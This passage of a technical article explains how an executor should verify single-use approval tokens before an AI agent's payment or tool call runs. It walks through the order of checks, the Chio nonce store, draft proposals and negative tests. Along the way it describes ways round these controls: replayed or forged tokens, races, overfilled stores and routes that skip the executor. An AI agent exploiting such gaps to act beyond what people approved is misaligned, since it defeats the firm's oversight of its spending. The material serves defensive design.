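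A periodic payment needs a cap on its total as well as a daily limit. If the accountant approves $500 for the week and the agent asks the wallet for a permission to spend $100 a day, that permission allows $700 over seven days, which is $200 more than the accountant approved.

Closure uses the object and the contract that will read it to work out the possible recipients, the largest total and the period. If it doesn't recognise the contract, it assumes the worst case. It rejected all 1,680 unauthorised objects and accepted all 450 authorised ones, with a median time of at most 12 microseconds for each type.

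The same researchers wrote Closure and most of the attack programs, so both could miss the same violations. They also tested with a program that composed its own sequences of operations. It found violations in 49 of 56 unauthorised objects and in none that Closure had accepted. It missed the other seven, so random testing alone wouldn't be enough.

The counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in real payments. You et al. generated 30 objects for each combination of fault and object type, so the figure of 570 depends on which faults they chose. They don't know how often agents or merchants produce each fault.

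A check also needs a trustworthy record to compare the payment with. The study included the verification step of x402, a protocol for web payments, which compares a payment with the merchant's stated requirements. This step applied to 780 unauthorised objects. It accepted 120 of them when the requirements followed the buyer's mandate and 690 when the merchant wrote the requirements. In the accountant's case, the executor should likewise compare the payment with her approval, not with figures from the invoice.

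### Limits on the effect itself

You et al. could calculate what a signed object allowed because they had the code of every contract involved. An executor rarely knows as much about the tools on an ordinary computer. A matching digest proves that the executor received the call the issuer hashed, but not what the tool will do with that call.

The difference is small for a narrow payment tool, which sends a stated amount to a stated account, but much larger for a shell command, whose effect may depend on other files, settings and programs. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found that a token bound to a call's recorded fields made no significant difference when those fields stayed the same and only the downstream effect changed.

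One response is to show the approver the effect as well as the call. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command in advance and reports the files it changed and the network connections it attempted. The report also shows how many events it left out and whether the trial run finished. The approver learns much more from this than from the command's text, but the real run may behave differently if something it depends on has changed since the trial.

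The firm can also limit what the tool can do. A sandbox that gives a program one folder and no network access prevents it from sending an invoice to a stranger, even if somebody approved the command by mistake. The payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the payee and amount in records that the agent can't edit. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) translates supported calls into a fixed description of their effects, which for a payment may include the payer, payee, currency, amount and source of funds. It refuses general code that has no such description or confines it within conservative limits.

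The system has to enforce these limits outside the program they restrict, or the program could remove them. The limits are also usually broader than a single approval. A $500 limit at the bank prevents a $5,000 payment but still allows $500 to go to the wrong supplier, so the executor needs the digest as well.

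## The order of checks at the executor

An executor can make every check correctly and still lose money if it makes them in the wrong order. It might mark a token as used before checking whether it is forged, or pay the supplier before recording the token as used. The procedure below combines the checks from the earlier cases. As in CapLease, each approval has a record marked Issued, Prepared or Committed, and the token's tag covers a reference to that record.

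```
handle(connection, request)
 1  caller ← authenticate(connection)
 2  token, call ← parse_strictly(request)
 3  t ← verify_tag(token, FIXED_ALGORITHM, ISSUER_KEY)
 4  require t.issuer = EXPECTED_ISSUER
    require t.executor = THIS_EXECUTOR
    require caller may present t
    require now is within t's validity period
    require t's policy version is current and t is not revoked
 5  c ← canonical_form(call)
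    require hash(c) = t.digest
 6  answer ← compare_and_swap(t.record, Issued → Prepared,
                              saving c and an idempotency key)
    require answer = FRESH
 7  receipt ← run(c, saved key)
 8  check the receipt, then change t.record to Committed

The executor refuses the call if a check fails, or if an error or timeout occurs, in steps 1 to 5. It also refuses if the answer at step 6 is USED. If an error or timeout occurs in steps 6 to 8, it replies "unresolved" and leaves the record as it is.

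recover()
    for each record marked Prepared:
        continue from step 7 with the saved call and saved key
```

Strict parsing in step 2 means refusing any request that two programs could read differently. If a request has two fields called "amount", one library may keep the first and another the last, so two components could read different amounts from the same bytes. The parser should also refuse a request that has no token or contains unknown fields.

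### Reasons for the order

The executor changes nothing until step 6, so it can refuse a request at any earlier step without using up a genuine approval. If it redeemed tokens before verifying them, a stranger could copy a record's identifier from a log file, attach a meaningless tag and use up the accountant's approval. The supplier would then go unpaid, even though the stranger would get no money. The tag check that Leong built for the file-deletion tool therefore has to come before redemption. So does the digest comparison, or a request with the wrong amount would use up a genuine token.

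Verifying first also protects the store from heavy traffic. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 80 microseconds to verify a token, while the broker in *Names Are Not Objects* took several milliseconds per request, mostly to save the nonce. If somebody sends thousands of forged tokens, the executor can discard them without waiting for its disk.

The accountant may withdraw her approval after step 4 has passed. In CapLease, a withdrawal changes the record that the compare-and-swap in step 6 checks, so the swap fails. A policy version stored in a different database doesn't get this protection, so the executor may act on a version that has just gone out of date.

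The executor has to redeem the token before it pays, or a second request could use the same approval while the first payment is still in progress. Solana's *durable nonces* describes the same order on a working blockchain, where a user can sign a transaction in advance with a stored one-time value. The network replaces that value after its checks and before it runs the transaction, and it keeps the new value even if the transaction fails.

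Because redemption comes first, the approval is used up and the supplier is unpaid if the executor crashes between steps 6 and 7. Recovery has to resume the same record, with the call and key saved in step 6, because a new approval would have a new key and the bank might pay the supplier twice. As with CapLease's retries, recovery may repeat the call only while the bank still honours the key. After that, or if the firm has since blocked the supplier, a person should find out what happened and decide what to do.

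### Seven requests for one payment

Suppose the issuer creates the $500 token at 12:00:00 and it expires at 12:01:00. The table shows what happens to seven requests. The repeated request follows the honest one, and each of the others starts with an unused approval.

| Request | Step that decides it | Record afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Passes all eight steps | Committed | $500 |
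| Same token again at 12:00:30 | 6: the record is no longer Issued | Committed | $500 |
| Forged token | 3: the tag is wrong | Issued | $0 |
| Genuine token, amount changed to $5,000 | 5: the digests differ | Issued | $0 |
| Two copies at once | 6: one copy succeeds and the other fails | Committed | $500 |
| Honest, with the store unreachable | 6: no clear answer | Issued or Prepared | $0 until the store returns |
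| Call without a token | 2: there is no token to parse | Issued | $0 |

The agent may have repeated the request because it never received a reply. By step 6 the executor has checked that the caller may present this token and that the call matches it, so it can safely return the saved receipt. The agent then learns that the supplier has the money. If the repeat arrives at 12:01:30, the executor refuses it at step 4 because the token has expired, and the agent has to ask the router for the result.

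The accountant's approval still works for $500 after the executor rejects the request for $5,000. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) suggests that the executor may instead cancel a token after a failed check, so that nobody can keep trying variations. But then anyone with a copy of the token could cancel the payment by sending it with a wrong amount. For a $500 invoice, it seems better to leave the approval intact and alert somebody after several failures.

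The hardest case is an unreachable database, which may change the record to Prepared and lose its connection before confirming the change. The executor can't tell whether its own request or a competing copy made the change, so it must not pay. It also shouldn't tell the agent that the payment failed, because the accountant might then pay by hand, and recovery would later find the Prepared record and pay again. The executor should reply that the payment is unresolved and that nobody should start another one.

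The last row covers a call that reaches the executor. A call sent straight to the bank skips all these steps. It fails only if the firm keeps the bank's key where only the executor can use it, as the gateways and credential brokers do.

### Three answers from the store

At step 6, the store returns one of three results, and only "fresh" permits the payment. "Fresh" means the compare-and-swap changed the record, and "used" means the record was no longer Issued. "Error" covers everything else, such as a timeout, a lost connection or damaged data.

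Developers can easily get this wrong by testing for the bad result. A program that refuses when the store returns "used" and otherwise pays will also pay after an error. A program that pays only when the store returns "fresh" will refuse after an error, and after any new kind of result that a developer adds later. AttestoPhoenix, a software library for authenticating requests, returns separate results for used, expired and unknown nonces. These give the caller the reason for a failure, but only one caller ever gets the result that permits it to continue.

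An error can also occur after the money has moved. BNB Chain's *replay store*, part of the documentation for a payment toolkit, requires that the token never become available again if a store error occurs after the blockchain has committed the payment. Without this rule, a developer might release the token so that the agent can retry, and the retry would pay the supplier a second time.

Some actions don't need single-use tokens. kaish's *nonce.rs* requires a confirmation for destructive commands, such as deleting files, and the caller can reuse that confirmation until it expires. The code allows reuse so that retries work, and it limits each confirmation to the files it names. Sending the same $500 twice always costs the firm money, but deleting the same file twice usually does no harm unless somebody has created a new file with that name in between.

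### The nonce store in chio-kernel

Chio's *execution_nonce.rs* is a working example of these rules. It is part of chio-kernel, a program written in Rust that stands between an agent and its tool servers. When chio-kernel allows a call, it can issue a signed nonce, in effect a single-use token, that lasts 30 seconds by default. The signature covers the agent's key, the permission that authorised the call, the tool server, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

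Before the call runs, the code checks the nonce's format and expiry, compares those five fields with the expected values, verifies the signature, and then tries to reserve the nonce. The store returns true for a fresh nonce, false for a used one and an error if it can't determine which, and the check succeeds only on true. Unlike the procedure above, the code compares the fields before it verifies the signature. This is safe because the code reserves the nonce last, so a forged nonce is rejected before it can change the store.

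The program that calls this code has to compute the expected values from the tool call it is about to run. If it copied them from the nonce, the comparison would always succeed.

Chio includes a simple store that keeps a list of used nonces in memory. If a thread crashes while updating the list, the store returns an error for every later request, because the list may be damaged. This is correct fail-closed behaviour, but the operator will probably restart the program, which erases the list and makes unexpired nonces usable again. The operator should therefore wait at least 30 seconds after a restart before accepting calls, or longer if the nonces last longer.

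The store can also return a wrong answer without any error. It holds 16,384 entries and discards the oldest when it is full. If agents redeem more than about 546 nonces a second, the store starts to discard entries before their 30 seconds are over, and it returns "fresh" when somebody replays one of those nonces. The rule about unclear answers doesn't help, because this answer looks clear. Only genuine nonces can fill the store, since the code verifies signatures first, but a busy system could still reach that rate. A safer store would return an error when it was full of unexpired entries.

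The store may also keep nonces for too short a time. By default, it keeps a nonce for 30 seconds after use. If a developer extends the nonces' lifetime to five minutes but leaves the store unchanged, a replay can succeed after 30 seconds. A second function passes a nonce's expiry time to the store, but the in-memory version doesn't use it. MPP, a payment library with a similar store, comes with a warning about this mismatch and a suggestion to keep entries for twice as long as the request for payment remains valid.

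These checks are off by default to keep existing installations working, so the operator has to turn them on. The operator also has to choose storage that survives a restart, which Chio's README for version 0.1.2 lists as optional.

### Proposals in Internet-Drafts

Sangam Das, an independent inventor, proposed a similar order of checks in a series of Internet-Drafts in August and September 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). These are individual proposals, not IETF standards, and they expire in February and March 2027 unless Das replaces them. The two general drafts on tool calls report no tests of an implementation. Das also lists pending patent applications on the ideas.

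The drafts start from the same fault that Mellafe Zuvic found in the agent frameworks. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) says that the host software runs whatever tool name and arguments the model outputs. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) makes the same argument about payments. A bank can verify that a payment message came through an authenticated channel without knowing whether anyone authorised that amount to that payee.

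*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) gives pseudocode for the executor. The executor checks that the token is intact and matches the call, the tool, the executor and the destination. It also checks the expiry time, earlier use and the policy version before consuming the token and running the tool. The draft states that "Timeout is not ALLOW". It also rules out software that logs a refusal but still runs the call, which can happen if a developer tests a new check in warning-only mode and forgets to switch it to enforcement.

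The last part of the pseudocode tests whether the token has been used, then consumes the token and runs the tool in one indivisible step, but it doesn't test whether the consumption succeeded. If a developer follows it literally, two requests can both pass the first test and both run the tool, because the indivisible step only makes them run it one after the other. Consuming the token has to fail if the token is already used, as a compare-and-swap does.

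The indivisible step also includes the tool call. This works for a USDC transfer on a blockchain, but not for a transfer by the accountant's bank. If a developer tries it with the bank and the bank's reply times out, the database rolls back the whole transaction, including the redemption. The token can then be used again, although the supplier may already have the money.

### The cost of refusing

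A fail-closed executor stops making payments whenever any service it needs is down. Suppose each payment depends on the router, the revocation service, the redemption record and the bank, and each is up 99.9% of the time. Each service is then down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If their outages don't overlap, payments stop for nearly three hours in total.

The accountant's token also expires if an outage lasts more than a minute. If the record is still Issued, the issuer can create a new token that refers to that record, so the accountant doesn't have to approve the payment again. The firm can reduce outages by running several copies of the store, provided they all agree on which records have been used. It can also let the agent read invoices without redeeming a token, since reading one twice does no harm. Das recommends lighter checks for low-risk calls, monitoring of the services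 involved, and a gradual introduction that starts with some classes of call.

Strict checks can block legitimate work even when every service is running. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system with two models on two benchmarks, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. They ran each test only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

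The system also lowers an agent's trust score each time it refuses a request, so one mistaken refusal can stop the agent from making payments for many calls. With the default settings, a refusal reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the sample banking policy requires at least 0.8 for a payment. Each normal call then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal calls before it can make a payment again. An accountant with many invoices to pay would probably ask somebody to switch the check off well before then. The firm should test how its penalties affect honest agents before it relies on them.

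### Emergency access

During a long outage, the firm may still have to pay somebody. Das allows emergency modes if the operator defines them explicitly, keeps them narrow and makes their use visible to the executor and in the audit log. A setting that lets every call through while the store is down would be too broad, because the agent could use it too.

The accountant's firm could use the bank's website as its emergency route. The accountant logs in with her own credentials, a colleague confirms the payment, and the bank applies a low daily limit. The agent must have no access to either person's credentials. The bank's log then shows who made each payment, even if the executor's log is unavailable.

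The greatest danger comes when the store returns, because recovery will send another $500 if the accountant has paid the supplier by hand and the record is still Prepared. The bank can't recognise the duplicate, because her manual payment didn't carry the saved key. Before she pays by hand, she should check whether the first payment has appeared in the account, although its absence doesn't prove that it never will. Before recovery starts, somebody has to match the manual payments with the records and close each Prepared record that they cover. The accountant should also withdraw any approval for the same invoice that is still Issued, or the agent could use it later.

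The firm also needs a way to stop every call at once, for example after somebody steals the issuer's key. Chio includes an emergency stop for this. Its operators should be able to reach it without going through the agent or the router, since either may be the cause of the problem.

### Negative tests for every release

A negative test sends a request that the executor should refuse. The table's forged, repeated and altered requests are a good start, but a team should also run tests for faults that ordinary use rarely reveals:

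- **Races.** Many threads present the same token at the same moment, and exactly one succeeds. Chio's own thread test gives each of its four threads a different nonce, so it doesn't cover this case, although Chio's README for version 0.1.2 lists separate concurrency and replay tests. Fatmi sent 1,000,000 duplicate requests through 64 workers on one machine and reports that no action ran twice.
- **Store failures.** The store fails before it changes the record, after it changes the record but before it replies, and by answering too late. The executor doesn't pay in any of these cases. Chio's unit tests don't include a failing store.
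- **Crashes.** The tester stops the executor after each step, restarts it and sends the token again. The test account shows at most one payment.
- **A full store.** The tester fills the store with unexpired tokens and then replays the oldest one.
- **Changed context.** The request arrives after a policy change or a withdrawal, or at the wrong executor. In Fatmi's test, none of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy succeeded.
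- **Other routes.** The tester calls every known interface to the payment service without a token, using whatever credentials the agent can reach.

Each test request should contain only one fault, so that the intended check has to catch it. Chio's test for altered nonces does this well. It changes the tool's name in both a signed nonce and the expected values, so the field comparison succeeds and only the signature check can refuse the nonce. The test also requires the refusal to be for an invalid signature. If a test changed only the nonce and accepted any refusal, the comparison would refuse the nonce first, and the test would pass even if the signature check did nothing.

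The tester should compare the reason for each refusal with the expected one, and then look at the record and the test account. The tester can also disable each check in turn on a test system to confirm that at least one test then fails. Every run should include a legitimate payment, because an executor that refuses everything would pass all the negative tests.

Some problems appear only in live use. Das proposes four things to look for in production logs. Every high-risk call should have a consumed token, and every mismatched digest should lead to a refusal, not a retry that skips the check. No agent should run a tool after more delegations than the policy allows, and no other route should be able to produce the same effect without the same checks. The executor's log isn't enough to check the last one, because a call by another route leaves no entry there. The accountant can look for such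 calls by comparing the bank statement with the Committed records and the list of emergency payments.
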